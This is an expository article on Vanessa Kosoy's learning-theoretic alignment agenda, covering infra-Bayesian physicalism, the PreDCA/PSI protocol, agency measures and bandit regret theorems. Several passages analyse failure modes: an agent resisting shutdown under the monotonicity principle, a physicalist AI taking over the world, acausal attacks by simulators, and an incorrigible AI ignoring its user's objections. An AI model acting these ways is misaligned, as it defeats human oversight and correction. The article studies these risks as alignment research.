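| Lamp | Worst expected loss if P not running costs 10 | Worst expected loss if P running costs 10 | The same, after the later repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies P | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Copies P 60% of the time | 4 | 10 | 6 |
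| Ignores P | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The agent that wants P to run has good reason to prefer the lamp that copies it. In the original theory, the agent that wants P not to run is indifferent between the lamps, because its worst case is always that P runs. Kosoy and Appel prove more generally that any loss function gives the same results as one whose loss never falls when the universe runs fewer computations. They therefore require every loss function to have this property, and call the requirement the monotonicity principle.

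The principle implies that no world can be worse than nothing. For a selfish agent, death is the worst possible outcome and an extra copy of itself can do no harm. Kosoy illustrated this to a reader with an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The agent must rank having neither experience as the worst outcome and having both as the best, however unpleasant one of the rooms is. The loss function the article suggests for selfish agents goes further by counting only the best-off copy. People do not seem to have such values, because they can imagine lives and worlds that would be better not to create. The principle also poses a safety problem, since it gives a selfish agent a strong reason to resist being switched off.

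*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists four possible responses and presents the first as the most plausible. The first is that perfect physicalists obey the principle but humans are not perfect physicalists, since evolution had no need to make them so. The second is that the formalism is wrong. The third is that nobody can be certain that death is the end, so someone who seems to prefer death is really hoping for an afterlife. The fourth is that we should accept the principle and change our minds about what is good. A year later, Kosoy wrote that every solution she knew still required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

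An AI that served people under this constraint might still do fairly well. It could choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but by then things would already have gone terribly wrong. It could also create several worlds and ignore the bad ones. In the article's example, an AI looking for a compromise between Alice and Bob makes a world for each and ignores any atrocities against Bob in Alice's world. Kosoy and Appel expected such cases to be rare but did not claim to have found them all.

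Some time after that review, Kosoy described a repair in a short post. Her husband, Marcus Ogren, published a full version, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, on 2 April 2025 and credited her with all of the mathematics. The new "conservative" bridge transform starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs as little as the hypothesis permits, and adds only what consistency requires. A program then counts as not running unless the hypothesis contains a reason it must run. This gives the last column of the table, where the agent that wants P not to run prefers the lamp that ignores P.

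Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar escape in 2021 but set it aside because more precise beliefs could then allow possibilities that vaguer beliefs had excluded. They expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn. Ogren confirms that the conservative transform has this defect. An agent that knows nothing about how P and the lamp are related confidently concludes that they are unconnected and that P is not running. If it then learns that P outputs 1, it concludes that P is running.

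It is still unclear how much this matters, because infra-Bayesian physicalism has no theory of learning, which Ogren calls the biggest remaining gap. Nobody has settled what regret should mean for a physicalist agent or proved a bound on it. Kosoy thinks part of the old principle will survive in a theory of learning, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can never confidently learn that one is not.

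### PreDCA: finding the user and reading off the user's values

In 2022, while the monotonicity principle was still in place, Kosoy proposed PreDCA ("precursor detection, classification and assistance"), an alignment protocol based on the new theory. The AI's task is to find the people who created it and pursue what they want. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* renamed the protocol physicalist superimitation (PSI) in 2023 and calls it a "hypothesized alignment protocol".

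Detection has the firmest mathematical basis. Under any given hypothesis, the bridge transform determines which programs the universe runs. Another formula scores a program as an agent by how few randomly chosen policies would serve a given goal as well as the program does, which also indicates what the program's goal is. Both definitions are exact, but it is a conjecture that they would pick out human beings and recover what those people value.

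The AI then looks for its precursors. An agent is a precursor if it could have acted so that the AI never existed, such as an engineer who could have refused to write the code. People whose existence depends on what the AI does are not precursors, so the AI cannot create people who would be easier to serve. It also cannot gain by altering its users, because it relies on what they were like before it acted on them.

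This definition fails when a hypothesis already implies that the engineer builds the AI. Asking what would happen otherwise then leads to a contradiction, so the test gives no answer. Kosoy suggested applying the test to slightly vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave open what the engineer does. She listed possible "major conceptual holes" in the definition of precursors among her main worries, and thought that only more mathematical work could settle the matter.

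Many people and animals might count as precursors, so Kosoy added a way to single out the user. To test whether one agent can affect another, the AI models the first as acting at random and measures how much information about those actions reaches the second. It can then look for an agent that it affects and is affected by. The user should complete this loop soonest because they are sitting at the screen. The measure is standard information theory, but the claim that it finds the right person is informal. Kosoy noted that a cleverly designed simulation might put a hostile agent in the user's place.

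To guard against that, the AI classifies precursors as benign (human beings), malign (such as Mu) or irrelevant (such as animals and earlier AIs), and discards every hypothesis that has a malign precursor. If Mu is running the simulation, Mu could have declined to run it, which makes Mu a precursor of the simulated AI, so the AI discards the hypothesis. Kosoy had no concrete plan for building the classifier. She hoped that measures of intelligence and computing power would help, along with a very rough model of the human brain, but this takes the problem outside computer science.

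In the last step, the AI combines the utility functions of the remaining precursors, or uses the user's alone, and acts on the result. Kosoy suggested adding her Hippocratic principle, so that an AI with good intentions would not do harm out of ignorance. Martín Soto, in *A Short Critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* (2022), doubted that the inferred values would be good enough. People have many systematic biases, and he thought even a very capable theory might fail to separate what everyone really wants from the quirks of one civilization. To infer values, Kosoy was relying on the theory of imperfect agents she had wanted since 2018, which still needed much more research.

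### The agreement conjecture

The classifier might be unnecessary. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two Bayesians with the same prior cannot disagree about the probability of an event once each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Kosoy conjectured that something similar holds for two physicalist agents that live in the same universe, have similar priors, can each see what the other sees, and have no special place in the world. She expects their beliefs to become compatible, however hard it is to translate between their points of view.

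AIXI-like agents have no such guarantee. A person and a machine need different bridge rules because they have different senses, so the same simulation can be simple for one and complicated for the other. Without bridge rules, this source of disagreement disappears. Kosoy also argued that a simulation good enough to fool the AI indefinitely must contain a detailed simulation of its user. The user should then find the simulation as plausible as the AI does. If the conjecture is true, the AI will come to believe only hypotheses that its user should also believe, and in all of them the user is the person it serves.

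Kosoy pointed out two difficulties herself. A simulation might include only a crude version of the user, and the AI would need some way of recognizing it. The theorem might also require the two agents to have similar values, which would make the argument circular, since it would guarantee that the AI comes to share the user's values only if it already does. She hoped to avoid the circularity but had not found a way.

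Another reader worried that a hostile optimizer might arise inside the shortcuts a practical AI would need for updating its beliefs, since it cannot check every hypothesis. A filter on hypotheses would not find such an optimizer. Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm that converges to the correct hypothesis, provably or at least by a well-supported conjecture. The reader accepted this answer, but it depends on a theorem that does not exist.

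*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* itself makes a more modest claim about hostile hypotheses. Acausal attacks are still possible against a physicalist agent, but Mu no longer benefits from a shorter bridge rule, so Mu's simulation should not be overwhelmingly more likely than Earth. The agent could then follow a cautious rule and act only where its serious hypotheses agree. The 2018 defence needed a prior that did not favour Mu too heavily, and physicalism offers a reason to expect one. But Kosoy and Appel had not yet defined the prior, and left even proposing a "natural candidate" to future work.

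### From an advisor's approval to inferred values

PreDCA also changed what Kosoy meant by an aligned AI. A DRL agent that is unsure whether an action is safe hands control to its advisor. Under PreDCA, the human is part of the world the AI studies, and the AI uses its knowledge of that person to decide for itself what to do. This is close to her 2018 thought experiment about reading a person's values from a complete description of their brain, except that the description is part of the AI's hypothesis about the universe, so nobody has to supply it.

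Kosoy relied on inferred values partly because, she argued, alignment methods that do not use them become much less safe if the AI is a physicalist. For example, designers might try to prevent dangerous long-term plans by making an AI care only about the near future. But a physicalist agent does not care when a program runs, so it would interpret "the near future" as runs of its own code with short histories as input. Its best plan may be to take over the world first and then run its code on whatever short histories it likes. The monotonicity principle also causes a problem for debate, a method in which two AIs with opposed goals argue in front of a human judge. Under this principle, extra computations cannot be bad for either debater, so one debater's gain cannot always be the other's loss.

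A year after the article appeared, Kosoy called PreDCA the most promising direction she knew for solving alignment, but she listed its "incorrigibility" among its main weaknesses. Once the AI is confident that it has identified its user and the user's values, it will defer to the user only as far as those values require. If it has made a mistake by then, the user's objections may not stop it. Kosoy thought that good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce this danger. She was also unsure how much to worry, because she considered the idea of corrigibility too vague to tell whether it was a real problem or a confusion.

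## The 2023 restatement: what changed since 2018

Kosoy restated the agenda in 2023, partly because most of the work since 2018 had been mathematics and readers often could not tell what it was for. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she writes that she had to explain this repeatedly in private conversations. Many people also equated the agenda with infra-Bayesianism. She says infra-Bayesianism is only one part of the agenda, and that its relevance to alignment is not even clear without the rest. She also hoped to attract more researchers, and needed a guide for competitors for ALTER's prize and a proper explanation of PSI.

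Kosoy mostly stood by the 2018 philosophy and added to the case for it. She argued that a theory helps even people who never calculate anything with it, just as knowing the concepts of heat, work and temperature helps someone reason better about engines.

Kosoy also argues that studying any poorly understood feature of intelligent agency is relevant to alignment. An AI without the feature is probably too weak to protect humanity. If an AI has it, the designers have built something they cannot explain, and because alignment is a small target, they have probably missed it. This argument explains why Kosoy is willing to work on any fundamental question about agents, but it doesn't help in choosing between them. It also assumes that designers must understand a feature to get it right, which an engineer who relies on training and testing would dispute.

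### Five problems and eighteen directions

Kosoy again starts from the defects of AIXI. She listed four in 2018. In 2023 she lists five problems and 18 numbered research directions for solving them. The directions are grouped only roughly by problem, since some apply to several.

| Problem | Research directions |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational limits | Compact languages for describing the world (1), deep learning theory (2) |
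| 1 and 2 together: traps | Metacognitive agents (6), approximate planning (7), expanding a set of safe actions (8) |
| 2. Frequentist guarantees: nonrealizability | Infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning (3), simplicity priors (4), regret relative to the closest hypothesis (5) |
| 2. Frequentist guarantees: better regret bounds | Learning how to represent the world (9), background processes the agent cannot affect (10), measuring how hard a class of worlds is to learn (11), separating structure from chance (12) |
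| 2. Frequentist guarantees: several agents | Population games (13), players who sometimes err (14), an infra-Bayesian veil of ignorance (15) |
| 3. Value ontology | Hidden rewards (16) |
| 4. Cartesian privilege | Infra-Bayesian physicalism (18) |
| 5. Descriptive agent theory | A measure of agency, ADAM (17) |

A frequentist guarantee describes how well an agent will do in each environment of some class, rather than on average over a prior. Regret bounds are the most common kind. Thirteen of the 18 directions concern such guarantees, and Kosoy gives several reasons for wanting them. She says an agent has learned a fact when it behaves as well as it could given that fact, so a theory of guarantees describes what agents can learn and how fast. This matters for alignment if an AI has to learn human values in a practical amount of time. She also sees no clear reason to expect an agent that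 is optimal on average over many hypothetical universes to do well in the actual universe, which its prior does not include.

The table helps explain the confusion with infra-Bayesianism. Infra-Bayesianism is only one of three approaches to nonrealizability, but physicalism and the veil of ignorance build on it, and other directions can use it.

The simplicity-prior approach relies on a theorem by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane. If every second bit of a sequence is 0 and the others follow no computable pattern, a version of Solomonoff's predictor still learns to expect the zeros. The remaining approach, agnostic learning, assumes that every hypothesis is wrong and requires the agent to do nearly as well as the closest one permits. If that hypothesis is off by 0.01 in the relevant measure, the agent may lose up to 0.01 per step forever. Kosoy shows how to restate this guarantee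 in infra-Bayesian terms. She still favours infra-Bayesianism, partly because she does not see how either alternative could reproduce its treatment of Newcomb's problem or lead to physicalism.

The third problem, value ontology, is that AIXI's goals can only be about what it observes. People care about things they never see, such as how many people have malaria. An agent could score each observation by the expected number of malaria cases given that observation, but this averages over possible universes, while a guarantee should hold in the actual one. Scoring observations also makes "aligned" hard to define, because a person and a robot have different senses and so would have goals about different things. The hidden-rewards direction instead defines rewards over states of the world that the agent observes only indirectly. Such rewards are harder to learn, even in a world without traps.

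### The password

The best-developed example in the restatement shows why good guarantees are hard to get even without traps. One might hope for a regret bound of the form

regret ≤ C · K^α · τ^β · T^δ, with δ < 1.

T is the number of steps. K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the environment, so it measures how much there is to learn. The diameter τ is the longest time an informed agent would need, on average, to get from one state to another. The constants C, α, β and δ must be the same for every environment. The hope is reasonable because Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proved, in a simpler setting, that regret grows only as the square root of the amount of information to be learned.

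An agent might face a terminal with two keys, 0 and 1, and an n-digit password. After every n digits, the terminal either unlocks or clears the entry so the agent can try again. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step the terminal is unlocked and 0 otherwise. A failed attempt rules out only the password entered.

If n is 20, there are 1,048,576 possible passwords, and the agent needs about 2¹⁹ (524,000) attempts on average, or more than ten million key presses. Yet the environment is simple to describe, since K is only about 20 bits more than the terminal alone requires. It also takes few steps to cross. Someone who knows the password but has typed a wrong first digit can finish the entry, start again and be in after 39 presses.

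The hoped-for bound fails badly, for example, when C = 1, α = 1/2, β = 1, δ = 1/2, K is counted as n, and the agent runs for 2ⁿ steps. An agent that knows the password earns a reward at nearly every step, while one that doesn't has time to try only 1/n of the possible passwords and usually earns nothing. The second agent's regret is about six times the bound for n = 20, about 2,000 times for n = 40, and more than a million times for n = 60. Larger values of C, α and β only move the failure to larger n, because the regret grows like 2ⁿ while the bound grows like a power of n times 2^(δn).

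A true bound therefore needs a factor of about 2^K, which makes it useless in practice for a world that takes 300 bits to describe. Kosoy thinks the problem is how theorists define the guarantee, because no method could infer random digits and the agent shouldn't be blamed for not knowing them. She proposes dividing a world's description into structure, such as the fact that there is a terminal with a password, and random detail, such as the password's digits. The exponential factor would then apply only to the random detail, so an agent in a highly structured world with few arbitrary codes could have a useful bound.

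This is only an outline of a theorem. In a later note, Kosoy adds that the same problem appears in a known class of environments with few states. Alessandro Ronca and Giuseppe De Giacomo avoided it there by assuming that an agent acting at random would probably reach every state. That assumption rules out environments where the agent needs a password to reach some states, and Kosoy considers their approach an interesting start but clearly not general enough.

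### A prior that is rich but cheap to use

Putting a time limit on AIXI's programs makes the agent computable, but typically still far too slow. Theorists have fast learning algorithms for worlds with few states, but these assume there are no traps, usually don't favor simple hypotheses, and cannot represent anything as complicated as the real world. Thirty objects with ten possible states each have 10³⁰ joint states, and the time and data that the standard methods need grow with the number of states.

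In 2018, Kosoy asked for a prior that favours simple hypotheses, covers a broad range of worlds and permits fast learning. In 2023, she calls it a frugal universal prior and makes the requirements more precise. An agent should be able to find a nearly optimal policy for any of its hypotheses in time polynomial in the lengths of the hypothesis and the agent's history. If there are no traps, there should also be a fast learning algorithm with a good regret bound.

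The main difficulty is finding a language that can describe complicated worlds, but only ones an agent can plan in. If thirty objects with ten states each don't affect one another, thirty short descriptions are enough, and a planner might handle the objects one at a time without listing all 10³⁰ joint states. One of Kosoy's candidates, compositional polytope-MDPs, builds large worlds from small ones by placing parts that don't interact side by side and by stacking slow processes on top of fast ones, as in the hierarchies of the 2018 outline. An agent can compute the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. But most things in the real world do interact, and in 2023 the language still needed more operations and a regret bound. The other candidates were string machines, which build automata from diagrams in category theory, and a logic, based on infradistributions, whose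 meaning was not yet fully defined.

Kosoy thinks it plausible that transformers, the neural networks behind language models, already learn according to a frugal universal prior. If so, a theory of deep learning might reveal what that prior is. As in 2018, she leaves this work to academics, but now partly because a breakthrough might make AI more capable, a possibility she had previously mentioned only in passing. This reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of the agenda, since a rich prior with a fast learning algorithm would make capable AI possible whoever found it. Kosoy concedes that the worry may apply to some of her other directions.

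### Agents that experiment with computations

Kosoy's most ambitious response to traps, and to the intractable planning problems they cause, is the metacognitive agent. This agent can act on the outside world and can also run programs of its choice and observe their outputs. Kosoy first called the idea "Turing RL" but dropped the name because reinforcement learning usually assumes a world without traps.

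Suppose a robot has to cross a minefield and has three maps, one of which is right. Calculating the route with the best chance of success may be very hard. Trial and error would be fatal in the field, but the robot can safely try routes in simulation as often as it likes. It can learn about computations this way, then use what it has learned to choose a real route. It may also learn which ways of learning work best and improve its own algorithm. This is how recursive self-improvement, a separate part of the 2018 outline, returns to the agenda.

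The approach also offers a way around nonrealizability. "The world behaves like program P" is a short hypothesis even if P takes far too long to run. A metacognitive agent can consider this exact hypothesis while remaining unsure what P would output. Part of its uncertainty about the world is then uncertainty about mathematics, which it can reduce by running other programs.

Even with perfect planning, the robot could not tell which map is right. In the example with two buttons, where the first press is final, a metacognitive agent still has no better than even odds in the worst case. Kosoy separates this difficulty from the computational one, which metacognition mainly addresses. The approach also requires that running programs be harmless. She thinks most programs are, but perhaps not all, since a program might exploit a hardware flaw or simulate a hostile agent that escapes. She suggests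 that the agent could reduce the risk by slightly randomizing the code it runs.

Garrabrant's logical inductors also form beliefs about computations, but Kosoy thinks they lack much of what an agent needs. Their guarantees cover beliefs but not achieving goals. They learn from theorems that arrive in a fixed order, which she expects to be astronomically inefficient, whereas her agent would choose which programs to run. To find a faster method, she starts from an older theory of learning automata. A learner can identify an unknown automaton with a modest number of questions if it can test the automaton on chosen inputs and receive a counterexample whenever it proposes a wrong guess. It was not yet known whether this would work for planning.

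### Games between agents

In 2018, games between agents were a test for incomplete models. By 2023 they had become a subproblem with three research directions, because an AI will have to deal with people and other AIs. The hardest question is whether learning agents would cooperate where standard game theory also allows them to betray one another.

In one of Kosoy's ideas, players are more likely to choose better strategies but sometimes err. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma 1,000 times. In each round, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both betray. A player who betrays a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. Against an opponent who always betrays, betraying every time earns 1,000 points, while tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move) earns 999. Against an opponent who plays tit-for-tat, betraying every time earns 1,004 points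 and tit-for-tat earns 3,000. Tit-for-tat is therefore the better choice if the chance that the opponent is also playing it is more than about 1 in 2,000. Players who make occasional mistakes will try it at least that often, so permanent betrayal is unstable. Kosoy conjectures that in any repeated game where the strategies are simple enough, such players end up with an outcome in which no player could do better without another doing worse.

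Another idea is to apply the infra-Bayesian treatment of Newcomb's problem to exact copies of one agent. Each copy can treat the others as Omega, since they will do whatever it would do in their place. If a copy doesn't know which role it will have, its best policy maximizes a weighted sum of the payoffs to all the roles. The weights come from its prior, which amounts to a notion of fairness. Kosoy hoped to extend this to agents that are merely similar, but had not proved a theorem for that case.

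### A measure of agency

AIXI models an ideal agent, but people are not ideal, so a theory that helps an AI learn their values has to provide a way to recognize imperfect agents. Such a theory could also help researchers study agents that arise by accident, for example inside a trained AI system. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had argued that it is essentially impossible to infer goals from behaviour alone, because one can always say that an agent's goal was to do exactly what it did.

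Kosoy proposes the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM), which assigns a score to a policy. For each pair of a goal and a prior, it takes the length of the shortest program that would achieve the goal at least as well as the policy does, judged by that prior, and subtracts the number of bits needed to describe the goal and the prior. The policy's score is the highest result across all pairs.

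Suppose a chess program plays so well that every program which wins as often is at least 10,000 bits long, and that 1,000 bits are enough to describe the goal of winning at chess and a suitable prior. The program then scores at least 9,000. A second program, also 10,000 bits long, plays through a list of arbitrary moves and nearly always loses. A very short program would do no worse, so the second program's score for the goal of winning at chess is negative. Assigning it the goal of playing exactly the moves on its list would not help, because describing such a contrived goal takes about 10,000 bits, which ADAM subtracts from the score.

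A policy's score can hardly exceed the length of its own shortest program, because the policy does as well as itself. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore suggests reading the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. AIXI's score is infinite. Changing the programming language used to measure length changes every score by at most a fixed amount, while an earlier intelligence measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter has no useful limit on this change.

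Readers pointed out weaknesses in the comments on the LessWrong copy, *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*. One noted that a few lines of code can tell a computer to search an astronomically large number of plans and choose the best. Such a program pursues its goal extremely well, but it gets a low score because it is very short. Kosoy replied that she knew this and regarded the 2023 version as a toy model. A realistic version would have to take computing time into account, ideally by using the frugal universal prior, so it depends on progress on the first problem.

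Another reader questioned Kosoy's conjecture that an ideal agent's behaviour essentially determines its goal, arguing that in Go, valuing a strange position at −1.01 instead of −1 should not affect the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was "obviously false" as stated, because one can change the value of anything that follows an action the agent never takes without changing the agent's behaviour. She suggested possible repairs, and a different reader found another kind of counterexample. These are problems for PSI, which depends on inferring a user's goals.

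### 2018 and 2023 compared

| Part of the agenda | 2018 | 2023 | Kosoy's reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Theory before algorithms | Unchanged | – |
| Deep learning theory | Left to academics | Still left to them | – |
| Efficient priors | One question within universal reinforcement learning | Problem 1 | Known fast methods cannot handle realistic worlds |
| Games between agents | A test for incomplete models | Three research directions | Interaction matters in the world and for alignment |
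| Measures of agency | A hoped-for theory of imperfect rationality | Problem 5, with a formula | Learning values, studying accidental agents |
| Newcomb-like puzzles | One of AIXI's four faults | No longer a separate problem | None, though infra-Bayesian laws can now represent them |
| Delegation | Main defence against traps | Not among the 18 directions | None |
| Daemons | A separate part | Divided among physicalism, metacognition and PSI | None for dividing them |
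| Recursive self-improvement | A separate part, lowest priority | Part of metacognition | Learning about computations may yield stronger guarantees |
| Physicalism | Absent, though Cartesian duality was a listed fault | Problem 4 and Direction 18 | Christiano's acausal attack led her to formulate the problem |

Kosoy calls the change in priorities slight, which is fair as a description of her aims, but her tools changed a good deal. The item on the new list closest to delegation was the "expanding safety envelope", in which the agent starts with some actions it knows are safe and discovers more by exploring them. This approach relies on the designers' prior knowledge instead of an advisor who can step in at any moment. The agent competes only with policies that stay within what it can safely discover, and Kosoy admits that with a rich prior it could identify new safe actions only approximately.

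The 2018 outline also covered AI for limited tasks. The restatement's goal is an AI that pursues its user's values without limits on its knowledge, methods or impact, which is consistent with the preference for a full superintelligence that Kosoy has expressed elsewhere.

Kosoy's treatment of computation also changed, though less visibly. In 2018 she put "strongly feasible" algorithms, which do not check hypotheses one by one, last in the order of work. The first problem on the list now includes the frugal universal prior, which requires something close to these algorithms. Kosoy does not say that she reversed the order, and the numbering need not reflect priority. But much of the rest of the agenda, including a realistic version of ADAM, depends on this prior, so it could no longer be left until last.

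### Doubts about corrigibility

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls an AI aligned if it does what is best according to the user's values and starting beliefs, while also using any further evidence it has. PSI does not aim for corrigibility, which many alignment researchers want and which usually means that an AI does not resist correction by its designers. Kosoy considers corrigibility an unnatural concept, and therefore hard to formalize or build into a machine. She is relatively pessimistic about approaches that depend on it.

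She had argued this more fully in her notes. Designers want to be able to correct an AI because they may have made a mistake that left it unaligned, but the same mistake could have ruined its corrigibility too. Corrigibility is well defined only if one specifies which parts of the design are assumed to be free of error. Her Hippocratic principle does this by assuming that the AI has some reliable information about what the user does and wants, and she thinks weak forms of corrigibility like this one may be feasible.

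A commenter suggested that advocates of corrigibility expect to learn how to give an AI a few simple properties before they learn what a fully aligned AI should want. Kosoy doubted that this was the motive at MIRI, where the concept originated. Even if she is right about MIRI, her argument has a gap. She shows that corrigibility needs an assumption about what works, but a few simple properties might be easier to get right than a complete account of human values.

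### Foundations before application

Kosoy's plan is to work on the theory of agents first, until there are fairly good solutions to the five problems and any others that emerge. She considers developing PSI the second priority at best until that work is much further along. She stresses that PSI is not the main motivation for the agenda. She thinks the case for a theory of agents is much stronger than the case for this protocol, and she expects the theory to help analyse rival proposals such as debate.

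PSI was still an informal model in 2023. The next stage would be a rigorous toy model with completely unrealistic assumptions, which researchers would replace one by one. At first the model's AI might not have to be computable, but by the end it should run in time polynomial in the length of its hypotheses. A later, semi-realistic model would describe something that people could conceivably build if they had a hundred years and all other work on AI capabilities stopped. Researchers would also have to answer the questions that fall outside computer science, such as those about human psychology. Engineers would build the system only after these stages, and would either formally verify its code or argue convincingly that its departures from the model do not matter.

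This order keeps the theory from depending on one speculative protocol, but postpones the evidence that would matter most to outsiders. The plan has no timetable and no precise test for when the foundations are good enough. Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution and thought progress had been good for the hours worked. She found it much harder to say whether the solution would come in time, because most of the work remained.

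## Results of 2024 and 2025

By 2023 Kosoy and Appel had proved that an infra-Bayesian agent can learn eventually, but they knew how fast only in toy settings. Most of the papers of the next two years addressed this gap by proving how quickly an agent's losses shrink in simple settings where it acts on a hypothesis that describes only part of its world. Another paper begins to address the problem at the top of the 2023 list, finding a language of hypotheses that is rich but takes little computation to use.

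### Bandits with incomplete models

A bandit problem is reinforcement learning without lasting states. In each round the agent chooses from the same set of actions, called arms after the lever on a slot machine, and receives an outcome and a reward. Theorists usually assume either that each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards or that the rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round. In the second case, a useful guarantee requires a modest number of arms, or rewards that depend on the arm in some regular way.

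Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), proved guarantees for problems that fit neither assumption. One example is a town that resets its traffic lights every day. Residents drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The average number of leisure trips is constant, but the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. There are infinitely many ways to set the lights, and drivers may abruptly change their plans when a red light gets slightly longer.

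Suppose there are 600 leisure trips and 400 trips on the crossing road each day, and all the lights have a 60-second cycle. A driver who reaches a light at a random time waits r²/120 seconds on average if the light is red for r seconds per cycle. The table gives the total waiting time, in seconds, for two settings.

| Setting | All leisure trips go to the beach | All leisure trips go to the cinema |
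|---|---|---|
| Every road red for 30 seconds | 10,500 | 10,500 |
| Beach road red for 20 seconds, cinema road for 40 | 8,667 | 14,667 |

The time lost under the equal setting never exceeds 10,500 seconds, so an agent that plans for the worst case prefers it, even though the other setting is better on a beach day.

The agent does not know the figures 600 and 400 at the start. A hypothesis here is a guess at these two averages, and it leaves the split between beach and cinema open. In general, a hypothesis h assigns to each arm x a closed convex set h(x) of distributions over outcomes, the simplest kind of infradistribution. An adversary picks a distribution from this set in each round and may take everything that has happened so far into account. If h is true, the regret over N rounds is

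regret = N · max over x of (min over P in h(x) of E_P[reward]) − expected total reward.

The agent therefore competes with someone who knows the two averages but not how the residents will split. This is a lower standard than competing with the best fixed setting in hindsight. Kosoy accepts it in order to assume so little about the drivers.

Her algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about whatever that hypothesis leaves open. It keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far, finds the one with the highest guaranteed reward, and plays that hypothesis's best arm many times in a row. If the rewards match the guarantee, the agent has no regret, because the true hypothesis is still in the set and cannot guarantee more. If the rewards fall short, the average outcome must conflict with the chosen hypothesis, and the agent can discard it along with many similar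 ones. This can happen only a limited number of times before the remaining hypotheses are nearly alike in all relevant ways.

The main theorem gives

regret = Õ( (R/S) · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N + C · D_Z² ),

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, D_W is the number of independent linear conditions that a hypothesis places on the average outcome, and C is the range of possible rewards. Since regret grows as √N, the average loss per round falls to about a tenth when the agent runs a hundred times as long. The number of arms does not appear, so it does no harm that the town has infinitely many settings to choose from. When there is a clear enough gap between good and bad arms, regret grows only as the logarithm of N.

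R and S are geometric parameters. R works roughly like a condition number, which measures how far a calculation can magnify small errors. S is the sine of the angle at which a hypothesis cuts through the space of outcomes. Suppose the average outcome lies in a disc of radius 1, and a hypothesis confines it to a straight line that passes 0.99 from the centre. Half of the line's length inside the disc is 0.141. If the line moves outward by 0.005, the half-length drops to 0.100, so the worst outcome on the line can shift about eight times as far as the line. The same movement would barely change the length of a line through the centre. An agent that only approximately knows a hypothesis near the edge may therefore badly misjudge what the hypothesis guarantees.

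Kosoy proves that any bound of this kind must depend on both R and S, but shows that both are harmless in some natural cases. In one, a doctor adjusts a patient's medicines every month. The probabilities of two symptoms follow known formulas with a few unknown constants, while a third symptom is unpredictable. When a hypothesis fixes some conditional probabilities in this way and leaves others open, S equals 1, its best possible value.

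A more serious restriction is that the hypotheses must consist of equations, such as "the average number of leisure trips is 600". People often know only that a quantity is *at least* a certain amount. Kosoy proves that the theorem cannot simply extend to such inequalities. For one natural family of them in D dimensions, regret must grow about as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). In 21 dimensions the exponent is 0.9, so making N a hundred times larger cuts the average regret by little more than a third. Infra-Bayesianism allows any convex set as a hypothesis, and this result shows that many of those sets are too hard to learn.

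### Which classes an agent can learn

In 2020 Appel called the question of which hypotheses allow an agent to learn good behaviour a big unstudied problem. Appel and Kosoy gave a fairly general answer in 2025. In their setting, the agent again makes the same kind of decision in every round, but the space of decisions and the convex sets can have almost any form. In one of their examples, fixed probabilities describe a household robot's movements and the objects around it fairly well, but describing people's behaviour requires a set of probabilities, and that behaviour may change in response to the robot's past actions.

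They adapt the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for ordinary hypotheses. Suppose an agent has an estimate of how the world responds to its actions and draws its next action at random from some distribution. Some hypotheses predict almost the same results as the estimate for the actions the agent is likely to take, so the agent will learn little about whether one of them is true instead. The coefficient is the largest expected loss under any of these hypotheses when the agent chooses the distribution that minimizes that loss. If the coefficient is small, then in every round the agent either does well or learns something.

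Similarity between sets of distributions has to be measured in one direction. If a coin's chance of heads is exactly 0.5, its tosses will never refute the hypothesis that the chance is somewhere from 0.4 to 0.7, but a coin with a chance of 0.6 also fits that hypothesis, and its tosses can refute the hypothesis that the chance is exactly 0.5. Appel and Kosoy therefore measure how far the estimate is from fitting inside each hypothesis. They also replace the sharp cutoff between similar and dissimilar hypotheses with a gradual one, and call the result the "fuzzy" coefficient.

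The coefficient depends on a tolerance ε for what counts as similar. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent has a good enough method of estimation, then regret grows more slowly than T^p for some p below 1, where T is the number of rounds. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve this. The theory thus identifies which classes an agent can learn at a reasonable rate, but it describes the rate itself less precisely. For example, when the coefficient shrinks as the square root of ε, the upper bound on regret grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound only as T^(1/2).

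The estimates come from a betting market like the one in Kosoy's forecasting theorem of 2017, with one bettor for each hypothesis. No bettor can keep winning, which limits the market's errors. For a finite list of hypotheses, this limit is now explicit. With a million hypotheses, the total error stays below about 19 units with 99% probability, however long the agent runs, and doubling the number of hypotheses raises the limit by about 0.7.

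An agent that acts also needs a pessimistic bettor, who bets that rewards will be lower than the market predicts. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm yields a reward of at least 0.7, the arm always yields 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, but an agent that trusts it will overrate the arm. The pessimistic bettor would make a steady profit from this mistake.

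Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to two cases. One is the linear bandits of Kosoy's thesis, where they reduce the bound's dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis space from quadratic to linear, matching the standard theory of linear bandits. With 20 unknown parameters, this change alone makes the bound 20 times smaller.

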